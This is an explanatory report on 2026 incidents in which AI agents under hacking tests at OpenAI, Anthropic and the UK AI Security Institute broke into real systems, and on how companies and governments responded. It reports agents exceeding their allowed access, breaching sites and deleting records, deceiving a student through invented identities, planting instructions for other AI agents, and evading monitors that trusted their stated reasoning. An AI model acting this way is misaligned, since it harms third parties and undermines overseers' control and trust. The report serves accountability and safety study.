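OpenAI published its apology on 28 September US time (29 September in Australia). The company admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner and kept the agencies informed as it learned more. It promised money to improve Australia's cyber defences and a local task force on cyber risks from AI, separate from the government's. It also offered to help work out how developers and governments should identify and disclose such incidents, and said it would send its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to appear before Parliament.

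The apology also described changes to how OpenAI runs its research. In the most important one, which Smalley and Greig quote, the company had blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned and now gave its models "cached content" instead. An agent in these environments reads stored copies of web pages. It can still study a copy of the Medicare portal, but it can't send a request with a hidden instruction to the government's server, because it has no connection to it.

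This would have prevented the Medicare breach, and it is similar to CERT-In's request, two weeks later, that developers block outbound connections by default. It also has the usual drawbacks of working offline. For example, a statistics portal generates tables from each visitor's choices, so a stored copy may lack the table the agent needs.

OpenAI added that its current monitoring would have detected the activity on the Australian sites and alerted staff to review it urgently. That is encouraging, but the company had already studied this incident in detail, and its monitoring may still miss an unfamiliar kind of break-in.

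### Jason Kwon's evidence to Parliament

Kwon appeared on 6 October before the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, the federal parliamentary committee to which Albanese had referred the breach. The committee met that day in the New South Wales state parliament building in Sydney. Altman had declined to attend. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, thought that Kwon's seniority showed OpenAI was serious about repairing relations, but that Altman would have drawn far more attention.

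Kwon began by apologizing and conceding that OpenAI's response had not been good enough. He told the committee that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", which abandons its reason for waiting in August. He said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately, update them regularly, and monitor the training of new models more closely. It was also reviewing its agents' test runs back to November 2025 for other breaches.

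The last commitment may matter most to people outside Australia. A search of old runs revealed the Medicare breach, and one that goes back to seven months before the breach could well reveal more. Kwon also said that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches in Australia and elsewhere.

He called the Australian breaches accidental and "not super sophisticated", presumably to reassure the committee. But if entering a government server did not take much sophistication, less capable models than OpenAI's may be able to do it too.

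Dave Orr, head of safeguards at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, told the same inquiry that the company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government websites. He said it would have told the government of any breach "within a matter of days or sooner", which Pearlman took as a dig at OpenAI. This was easy to promise because Anthropic had not had to report a breach, but it showed that a competitor considered a delay of days, not weeks, reasonable.

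The Australian public was already wary of AI. In an August survey by JWS Research, before anyone in Australia knew of the breach, 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity. The government's position was more complicated because it also hoped that American AI companies would invest in research in the country.

### The review's findings and the rules that may follow

On 10 November, Albanese released the rapid review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Australia would create an AI safety regulator and require AI companies to report hacks.

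The wording on reporting is weaker than that. PM&C's third recommendation asked the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", so by accepting it, the government committed itself only to considering a duty to report. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations created no new obligation and set no start date. If an OpenAI agent had entered a government website the next day, the company would still have been free to choose when to report it and to whom, limited only by its own promises.

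If the government does write such a rule, its effect will depend heavily on when the reporting period begins. In the Medicare case, a deadline of three days after the developer discovered the breach would have removed almost all of the 29 days between discovery and email, but none of the 54 days before discovery. As with the Indian disclosures, a developer that never looked through its old runs would have nothing to report, so a reporting duty would work better alongside a duty to monitor agents while they run.

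The proposed scope includes "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". That might well cover the failed attempt at the Institute of Health and Welfare, which OpenAI's own threshold excluded.

The review's recommendations also include options for a criminal "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Some countries already use laws of this type against bribery. Prosecutors do not have to show that a company's leaders wanted the wrongdoing. The company is liable for failing to stop it, but can usually defend itself by proving that it took proper precautions. Such an offence would fit an agent under test fairly well, since nobody would need to settle what the agent intended. Deciding what counts as proper precautions would be harder, because developers are still finding out how their agents get past controls.

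PM&C also recommends that the government work with OpenAI's Australian task force, exchange staff with leading AI companies, and encourage those companies to do research and safety work in Australia. It says the purpose of the last recommendation is to increase the government's leverage. A government that is courting companies may hesitate to punish them, but officials who understand how the companies test their models would be harder to put off with inadequate answers.

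On 10 November, the government released only the recommendations. PM&C has since published the full report, *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. The department found that the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure were "inadequate", though it said the company had been constructive since then.

It also criticised the government. Agencies had well-tested procedures for malicious attacks, but these were not designed to recognise an incident like this one. Officials were unsure whether it was anything new, so nobody considered its wider implications early on. This helps explain why the Prime Minister's office did not hear about it for nine days. A flaw in a public statistics website is usually a minor matter when no records are stolen and there is no hostile attacker, but this one became a national matter because an OpenAI agent had entered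 the site.

PM&C similarly judged that the incident mattered less for its immediate damage than for what it revealed about Australia's preparedness. It expects more incidents and advises agencies to retire old technology, put fewer systems on the open internet and use AI to defend themselves.

When Albanese announced the breach, the government already intended to legislate on AI standards, and he said lessons from the breach would shape the law. Information Age reported on 1 December that the government was looking to introduce dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027.

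## The companies' own reports: OpenAI, Hugging Face and Anthropic

The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 led OpenAI to the Medicare case and prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found four incidents. The companies disclosed the breach and the four incidents themselves, but a Reuters report in The Straits Times mentioned them alongside the Indian and Australian cases.

### The test that led to Hugging Face

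OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit a piece of software and retrieve hidden text called a flag. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that the agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access. They could install software only through an internal server that fetched it from outside. The models ran with reduced safeguards, as in OpenAI's other hacking tests.

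Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI found 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the breach. Agents that were stuck exploited previously unknown flaws in the internal server to reach the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might store the solutions, and broke in to get them.

OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately, but they left messages for one another on the internal server to divide up the work and share passwords. One agent paused after writing in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Some agents refused to take part.

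Attacking Hugging Face also did not raise the agents' scores. Most of the agents already had their flags, which they had worked out from ExploitGym's public code. They kept going because they had read that the grading program would also check whether they had used the intended flaw, but OpenAI's version of the program made no such check.

### What the agents reached

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July. The agents reached a database, internal credentials, some of the company's code repositories and five customer datasets that appeared to be related to the test. They ran commands on dozens of servers and took full control of one.

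OpenAI reported that some agents also copied private evaluation data into a public dataset on the site, where outsiders could have seen it.

Developers download models from Hugging Face and run them on their own computers, so an intruder who altered a popular model could have reached many other organisations. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

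Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported on 28 July that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had also broken into the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. In an update that day, OpenAI wrote that its agents had entered four accounts on four services during the incident. They used one to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read what was in the other two.

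In the same update, OpenAI said that models had entered "a few accounts" during other evaluations, using credentials that anyone could find online. CERT-In later described the same means of entry in the Indian cases. This weakness is common, so the resemblance doesn't show that the cases are connected, and OpenAI did not say which countries the account owners were in.

### Who noticed first

Hugging Face was the first to detect the intrusion. It analysed the intrusion with its own AI tools and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent system had carried it out, though it did not yet know whose agents they were. It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

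OpenAI's monitoring detected unusual use of credentials inside the company on 19 July. Its staff connected this with Hugging Face's announcement on 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed its involvement the next day. Fortune (2026) concluded that OpenAI apparently had not known about the outside hack until Hugging Face disclosed it.

OpenAI's first statement could easily have misled readers into thinking that OpenAI had caught the attack on Hugging Face's servers. Straight after describing the attack, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which was true of the activity on its own network. The timeline OpenAI published on 26 August makes the order of events clear.

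That timeline also shows that OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the agents. During training in late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 4 July, the agents overloaded the internal server and crashed it. OpenAI's security staff removed exposed credentials, blocked one of the agents' routes and rebuilt the server. Rebuilding it also erased the message board. But those leading the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating, and OpenAI restarted the hacking tests. By 8 July, the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet. The next day, they broke into the application on Modal.

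Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI missed some of the signs and failed to act on others. This is harder to excuse than the flaws in the server, which OpenAI couldn't have patched because nobody knew about them. About six weeks before the agents attacked anyone else, OpenAI's staff had seen them online when they should have been offline.

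Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. When The Record reported this, it was unclear whether his company would withdraw its report to law enforcement. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* lists what he wanted in return, including $100 million worth of computing power for building cyber defences and the release of the details for others to study. OpenAI, which published a technical report in August, called the breach a "warning shot" that should never have happened.

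### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident on 9 September. Reuters' mid-October count of "at least four" matches Anthropic's total. The count does not include an incident with Claude Mythos 5 that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own testing.

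All four incidents began with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which Claude had to break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve a flag. Irregular, an outside company that builds such tests, made the exercises. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but it was online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

| Claude model | Date | Real target | Harm |
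|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | A third party's system | Took credentials, gained administrator access, changed settings and read personal information |
| Opus 4.7 | April to July 2026 | A company with the same name as the fictional target | Took credentials, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Mythos 5 | April to July 2026 | A security company, reached through a malicious software package | The package ran on 15 systems; Claude used stolen credentials to enter the security company's database |
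| Internal research model | April to July 2026 | A company's internet-facing application | Read credentials and broke into the application |

The description of the harm in the January case comes from OffSeq's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026), and the other entries come from Anthropic. In July, Anthropic gave no individual dates for the later incidents, writing only that the earliest were from April. The four incidents involved seven runs because Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs.

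As with ExploitGym, the models had often hit an obstacle in the exercise before they attacked real systems. Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company, found a real one with the same name online, and attacked it. In all four runs, it identified the company as real but continued. The internal research model couldn't reach its target and scanned about 9,000 others before breaking into one. It stopped when it determined that the system was unrelated to the exercise.

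The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to end the task when it could not reach its target. According to Anthropic, it had no way to do so and went on to break into real systems. Anthropic has studied this case less closely than the others but does not consider it more severe.

Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. To open an account there, it first tried to find money for a phone number. PyPI's security systems removed the package in less than an hour, but by then a security company's scanner had installed it to check it for malware. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems it saw gave the year as 2026, which was correct.

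### How Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It said Claude had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of the exercise. It also said its models had used a connection that was already open, whereas OpenAI's had broken out of isolation.

By September Anthropic had largely abandoned this explanation. The open connection still explained how Claude got online, but Anthropic now attributed what Claude did there to two faults in the models: biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and recklessness in pursuing their tasks.

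Mythos 5's stated belief that it was in a simulation was probably not what kept the attack going. The best evidence comes from experiments in which Anthropic restarted the model at different points in the recorded run and changed what it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but barely changed its actions. Only unambiguous proof made it stop. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the run without the preceding text, the copies were much more likely to judge that the systems were real.

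In its July account, Anthropic had pointed out that the newest of the three models stopped when it realised its target was real. But when Anthropic's experiments reran that model from points in the same record, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. The results for Opus 4.7 were more encouraging. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

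Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 and rewarded one of them for accepting failure on deliberately impossible tasks. It suspected that this training made models lazy, and its employees found the other version more usable, so it released that one. Anthropic now considers this a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

In a simulated exercise based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, still did so roughly 30% of the time. These figures are hard to interpret because the newer models acted only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true.

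Anthropic conceded that what Claude wrote did not justify such strong claims about what Claude believed. It deserves some credit for publishing evidence against its own earlier account. But the revision took six weeks of research on complete records, which is a reason to be cautious about the companies' accounts of the Indian cases.

### Searching the records of old runs

CERT-In wrote that AI companies had discovered the Indian intrusions through internal reviews. Anthropic has described its own review in the most detail. That review examined transcripts, which record what a model wrote, the commands it gave and the results it received.

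On 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 runs of hacking tests in which Claude might have had internet access. It found suspicious transcripts and halted all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents, and it notified the affected organisations on 27 July. One was hard to reach, and the other two had not noticed the intrusions, much like the organisations in India. OpenAI took at least 29 days to notify those affected in the Medicare case.

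This fast search missed a batch of transcripts that included the January incident. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic came across the batch in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including ordinary training runs and tests that had nothing to do with hacking. No company has enough staff to read so many, so it worked in two stages:

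1. An automated scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total.
2. Claude read the flagged transcripts and looked for unauthorised access.

The search found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity". This is fairly strong evidence against another serious case, but the wording doesn't rule out milder ones. The method also depends on one Claude model judging another correctly. In a separate test, Anthropic checked whether a monitor it uses to review past activity would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions, the monitor flagged about 50%. A review that trusts what agents write about themselves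 could therefore miss the incidents it is meant to find.

OpenAI's review has produced a much longer list, released in instalments. Forlini (2026) reported in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that the company disclosed six incidents in mid-September, the first under a new disclosure framework. Fried and Sabin (2026) added in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was introducing a process for reporting safety problems internally. On 26 September, SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026) reported unexpected activity by its models on several American government sites.

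By that date OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two of them critical but had taken months to discover and disclose them.

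OpenAI's figure of a hundred organisations and Anthropic's figure of four incidents measure different things. OpenAI counted organisations it had warned, some perhaps about minor activity, while Anthropic counted break-ins above a certain severity. The companies may also have given their agents very different amounts of internet access. OpenAI's agents may be far more dangerous than Anthropic's, but these figures aren't enough to establish that.

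METR (2026) reported on 31 August that what it called an initial scan of its own past evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

These reviews help explain why so many reports appeared between July and October. Anthropic's earliest known incident dates from January and the Medicare breach from June, but the companies found them only when they went back through their records. The timing of the announcements therefore reflects when companies searched, and does not show that agents suddenly began entering live systems more often. The Indian disclosures may be part of the same wave, although neither company has publicly said that its agents entered Indian systems.

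### What the companies changed in their testing

Before July, OpenAI had monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run them on the ExploitGym tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It now requires such monitoring whenever a model uses tools in training or evaluation, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the breach. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

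OpenAI also paused some of its training, built more isolated sandboxes and tightened the limits on internet access. It is expanding its use of grading programs that reward a model during training for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible. This addresses the cause more directly than a stronger sandbox does, because the agents looked for a way out after they got stuck.

OpenAI also found that the ExploitGym models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases when it ran them with the instructions and harness of its public ChatGPT product. Developers can't use these protections in a test of maximum hacking ability, but keeping them for the many tests with another purpose could be an easier precaution.

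Anthropic's problem was different. Its own computing clusters already blocked outbound traffic by default, but the block didn't cover the tests, which ran in an outside partner's environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company paused its hacking tests and some of its training while it built a real-time monitor. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets online, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

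Anthropic has also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow new rules:

- Keep the test offline by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape from the sandbox beforehand, under close human supervision.
- Confirm that each task has a solution.
- State which systems the model may attack. Boundaries should be instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access").
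- Monitor each run as it happens and stop it if the model leaves the permitted area.

The rule about wording is a small change that could matter a good deal, because an instruction still applies when the sandbox fails. A description may turn out to be false, as it did in all four incidents, and a model that unexpectedly has internet access must then infer what that means.

Both companies had moved towards offline testing before CERT-In asked for it in October, so the request may matter more to developers that have not yet had an embarrassing incident. Anthropic still allows some tests to use the internet, and safety in those tests depends on monitoring and on the model staying within its limits.

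Nearly everything known about these incidents comes from the companies responsible, so outside investigations are valuable. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their own report on the behaviour of OpenAI's models in August. Anthropic signed an agreement giving METR at least eight weeks to investigate its four incidents. The agreement also gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allowed employees to share confidential information. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October that METR's researchers were getting the same access to internal systems as employees. They can use it to look for incidents that Anthropic's own searches missed, as its first search did in July.

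## The United Kingdom and other governments with reports of their own

Britain reported stray agents before Australia or India did, and in its case the government was running them. On 4 August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests advanced models, disclosed that agents in one of its hacking tests had targeted real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its staff had discovered this a week earlier.

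### A hacking test with an open internet connection

The agents had to break into a cyber range, a simulated network, and find a protected piece of data. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times across an existing range and a new one to compare the two ranges. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for 35.

AISI ran the agents in virtual machines separated from its other computers, but gave them internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, much as OpenAI had reduced the safeguards in its own hacking tests.

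Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions outside the test, across 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The five remaining models took none in their 44 runs.

The runs were not entirely independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used those accounts. Without this help, some of the nine runs might have stayed within the test.

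*More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) described the agents as escaping, but AISI denied that they had broken out of the sandbox. The difference matters for prevention because OpenAI had to repair a barrier after the Hugging Face breach, whereas AISI had to reconsider its decision to leave internet access open.

The Guardian reported that the models had "stunned" AISI, according to WorldPing's news brief *Rogue AI agents created fake online identities in another hacking attempt*. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) was instead surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access, and found it "entirely unsurprising" that they then attacked real targets. He is right that the open connection made the attacks possible, but it is only part of the explanation, because agents in the other 112 runs didn't attack anyone outside the test.

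### The attack on myNetwork

In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent searching the internet for words related to its task found a software developer who had nothing to do with the test. The developer's email address used a domain that the agent had already seen in its sandbox's record of recent address lookups, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The agent mistakenly concluded that infecting the developer's software would give it control of a machine in the cyber range. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 mistook two developers for legitimate targets because of similar coincidences.

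The attack took about a day and a half:

1. The agent opened a GitHub account and proposed a change to myNetwork, a program for scanning networks. It presented the change as a fix for a crash, but the code would have installed malware.
2. It tried several ways to get the change accepted. It hid instructions for the developer's AI coding assistant in a bug report on another of the developer's projects, and it emailed two developers under invented names, with malware in some of the messages. It also left a fake notice telling the next AI agent to read it that the change already had approval.
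3. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, spotted the malware and posted a public warning. The agent denied that there was any, altered the code to look harmless, and at one point claimed that the malicious part was left over from private testing.
4. The agent created a second account in the name of Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany, who said she had checked the code and found nothing wrong. In AISI's summary of its reasoning, the agent planned to delay her comment "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The first account then thanked her for her independent verification.

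Demir had been looking for projects to improve his CV after more than 20 companies turned him down for internships. He told Reuters (2026) that the replies made him wonder whether he was wrongly accusing someone, and that he had thought the agent was human "because it was clearly lying to me". He ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot about it, which confirmed his suspicion. The developer rejected the change.

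This was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an intruder tampers with software to reach the people who use it. If the developer had accepted the change, anyone who installed the new version of myNetwork could have received the malware. Mythos 5 had also put a malicious package on PyPI in one of Anthropic's own tests, but it did not have to persuade anyone to approve that package. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that the agent had gone from autonomous hacking to "interactive deception".

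The agents in India and Australia got in through leaked credentials, loose permissions and a flaw in a website, all of which an organisation can fix. Such fixes would not have protected myNetwork, which depended on someone reading the proposed code carefully and not giving way when two apparently knowledgeable people disagreed.

### How AISI stopped it

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code. They ended every run within an hour of the alert. SC Media reports that AISI also suspended its staff's access to four models, including Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

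AISI then worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had dealt with. It has found no resulting real-world harm, although the agent briefly gained access to an isolated environment where a suspicious outsider was testing its code.

An hour is very fast compared with the 54 days OpenAI took to document the Medicare breach, but it is counted from the alert, which came three days after the activity began. AISI was not monitoring the agents' actions in real time. Its general security monitoring happened to catch the Tor traffic. Demir probably noticed the attack before AISI did, since the agent had time to argue with him from two accounts before the run ended. AISI conceded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

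### What the agents had permission to do

AISI published the exact instructions it gave the agents. The security expert Bruce Schneier pointed out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had done this for its incidents. AISI had not told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid tricking people. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) concluded from the instructions that the models had found loopholes rather than broken rules, and compared the models to a genie. A commenter on his blog quoted a line from the instructions that encouraged the agents to "try different methods and tools" when their first approach failed.

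In some runs, AISI also gave agents on the harder range the instructions for the easier one. These agents had reason to conclude that they could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. This resembles the ExploitGym tests, where OpenAI's agents got stuck on tasks that may have been impossible. The wrong instructions don't fully explain the behavior, because other agents strayed with the right ones.

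Schneier's argument shows that AISI wrote poor instructions, but it doesn't show that the agents had permission. Although the instructions did not forbid attacks on strangers, a task set on a simulated network doesn't imply permission for them. GitHub and the developers never agreed to the attacks, and GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service.

The agent's understanding of the situation is less clear, because in its reasoning it sometimes treated its surroundings as the real world and sometimes as part of the test. If everything had been simulated, deceiving a simulated developer might have been a legitimate way to win. The cover-up shows that the agent could work out what would make a human reader suspicious, but it would have needed to do that in a game too.

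AISI had an earlier warning. In a July analysis of cheating in its cyber tests, it described a model that ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own test systems. The attempt failed and set off a security alert. Every model in the analysis sometimes tried to cheat. AISI later admitted that it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and had not revisited the decision quickly enough as models improved.

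It now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, and is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a run. It is also checking that tasks can be solved by the intended route, and reviewing old evaluations for incidents it may have missed.

### When a government finds out for itself

Australia and India learned of their cases from AI companies and had to rely on those companies for much of their information about what the agents had done. AISI had the full records, so it could publish that 10 of its 122 runs went wrong. That rate may not apply to other tests, but it is far more informative about how often intrusions happen than CERT-In's report, which gave no figures.

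Out-Law, a law firm's news service, mentions commentators who suspected that the earlier OpenAI and Anthropic incidents were a stunt to show off how powerful the companies' tools were. AISI, a government body that doesn't sell models, saw similar behaviour in its own test and had to admit its own mistakes to report it, which makes that suspicion harder to sustain.

The British government was in a more awkward position than Australia's in other ways. In Australia the agent had entered a government website, and the prime minister could demand an explanation from OpenAI. In Britain a government body, AISI, had chosen the task and the level of internet access and had switched off the safeguards, so it was responsible for much the same decisions as OpenAI was in the Medicare case. At least one of the people its agent tried to deceive was abroad. AISI was also investigating itself, which gave it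 the same incentive as the companies to describe the incident mildly. It planned an independent review by METR.

A government's own tests can't replace reports from companies. AISI examined 122 runs, while Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. No improvement to AISI's monitoring would have let it detect an OpenAI research agent entering an Australian website, because the run took place inside OpenAI.

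### The United States

OpenAI's agents also reached American government websites during testing. *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites* (Moon, 2026) named sites run by the Commerce Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Education. CBS News published *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026) the same day, 26 September.

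The headlines differ in how serious they make the event sound. "Infiltrated" suggests a break-in, while "accessed some data" could describe something much milder. SecurityWeek wrote only that the models had "engaged with" the sites. A milder event would resemble the borderline case at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

These accounts rest on OpenAI's disclosure, which is good evidence that agents strayed onto American government sites but is not a report by the American government. The United States would have a report of its own if one of the departments, or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, publicly confirmed unauthorised access.

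### Two cases that do not add a country

Attackers used AI agents against government systems in Taiwan in early July, according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*. The security firm Dream found the attackers' working files. The attackers' software ran up to eight agents at once and reportedly cracked 85 employee accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records over roughly four days. The attack did far more damage than the agent is known to have done in the Medicare portal. But the agents in Taiwan did what the attackers wanted, so the case belongs with the criminal campaign in CERT-In's advisory rather than with the test agents.

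The other case is a small one from Australia. On 11 August, the Australian Signals Directorate published a notice about an AI assistant that had changed a gym's booking system without approval so it could reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. ASD (2026) was responding to a report by ABC News, the national broadcaster. The assistant exceeded what its user had approved, but it was working for a customer, not being tested. Australia is on the list anyway because of the Medicare breach.

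### At least three countries

Three governments, then, have published reports of agents under test that acted without authorisation:

| Country | Date of announcement | Who announced it | How the government found out | What the agents targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4 August 2026 | AISI | Its own security monitoring | Software developers and their projects on GitHub |
| Australia | 24 September 2026 | The prime minister | An email from OpenAI | Government websites |
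| India | 15 October 2026 | CERT-In | Disclosures by more than one AI company | Unnamed Indian organisations |

The phrase "growing list" of countries is accurate in the sense that the number rose from one to three in ten weeks, but the list is still short. Only Australia and India reported that agents had entered systems in their own country. The British government has seen agents stray, but it has not reported that they broke into British organisations.

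Reports of individual incidents have increased much faster. On the day of the British announcement, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) already described a "growing string of disclosures". The earlier disclosures had come from companies.

The count of three is also a minimum. CERT-In published its cases in a technical advisory, and a similar notice from a smaller agency might attract little attention abroad. Other governments may know of incidents they have not announced. OpenAI sent warnings to more than 100 organisations, but such warnings lead to a national report only if a government decides to publish one.

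## How news coverage put India on a list of countries

Within a day of CERT-In describing the Indian cases, journalists had compared them to incidents abroad and called the agents "rogue." CERT-In had not mentioned any incident abroad or used that word.

### How the story spread

CERT-In issued the advisory late on Thursday, 15 October. Many readers learned of it through news agencies, which sell finished articles to other outlets. The New Indian Express had a report from the Press Trust of India (PTI), an Indian agency, online by 7.52 the next morning. PTI followed the advisory closely and used CERT-In's verb, writing that the agents had "reached" live systems.

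Other outlets began publishing Reuters' report online around midday, Indian time. The Pakistani broadcaster Geo News posted *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, says govt* (2026) at 12.49 pm. In the same minute, Deccan Chronicle posted *Autonomous AI Agents Access Live Systems of Indian Orgs* (2026), which used PTI's text. The Straits Times in Singapore published Reuters' report about 25 minutes later.

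An outlet that buys an agency's article may write a new headline or trim the text, but it usually does no reporting of its own. The Reuters articles published in Singapore and Pakistan, for example, are almost identical. A reader who saw the story on five sites was seeing one or two agencies' readings of a single CERT-In advisory, but could easily have believed that five newsrooms had confirmed it. For the test-agent cases, CERT-In was itself relying on what AI companies had told it.

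TechCrunch, an American technology site, also covered the advisory on 16 October. Bot Mutiny links to the article, whose web address contains the plainest version of the idea that India had joined a list: "India becomes the latest country to report rogue AI agent activity".

Anadolu, Turkey's state-run news agency, wrote a more restrained account. The Express Tribune published it in Pakistan on 17 October as *AI agents accessed Indian computer systems without authorisation* (2026), without the word "rogue" in the headline or the text. The day before, the same newspaper had run Reuters' version, which used "broke into" instead of "accessed".

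Specialist and longer pieces came later. Abdullahi (2026) wrote *AI Agents Accessed Corporate Data Without Detection, India Warns* for the security trade press on 20 October. Ten days later, Pereira (2026) described "AI attacks" on India in *Black October Gets Worse*. By mid-November, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had published *What AI Agent Attacks Mean for India’s Cyberspace*, in which Goswamy (2026) called the response an early test for India and the United States.

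### What each outlet set beside India

Reuters listed earlier cases: OpenAI's breach of a start-up in July, at least four incidents that Anthropic had disclosed, and an OpenAI agent's hacking of an Australian government website. Reuters did not name the start-up, which was Hugging Face.

This list mixes company disclosures with government reports. The Hugging Face and Anthropic items came from companies, and no government had announced them as incidents in its own country. Australia's prime minister announced the Medicare breach, although Reuters mentioned only OpenAI's apology for it. In India's report, the government described what companies had disclosed. The four items therefore include only two countries with reports of their own, Australia and India.

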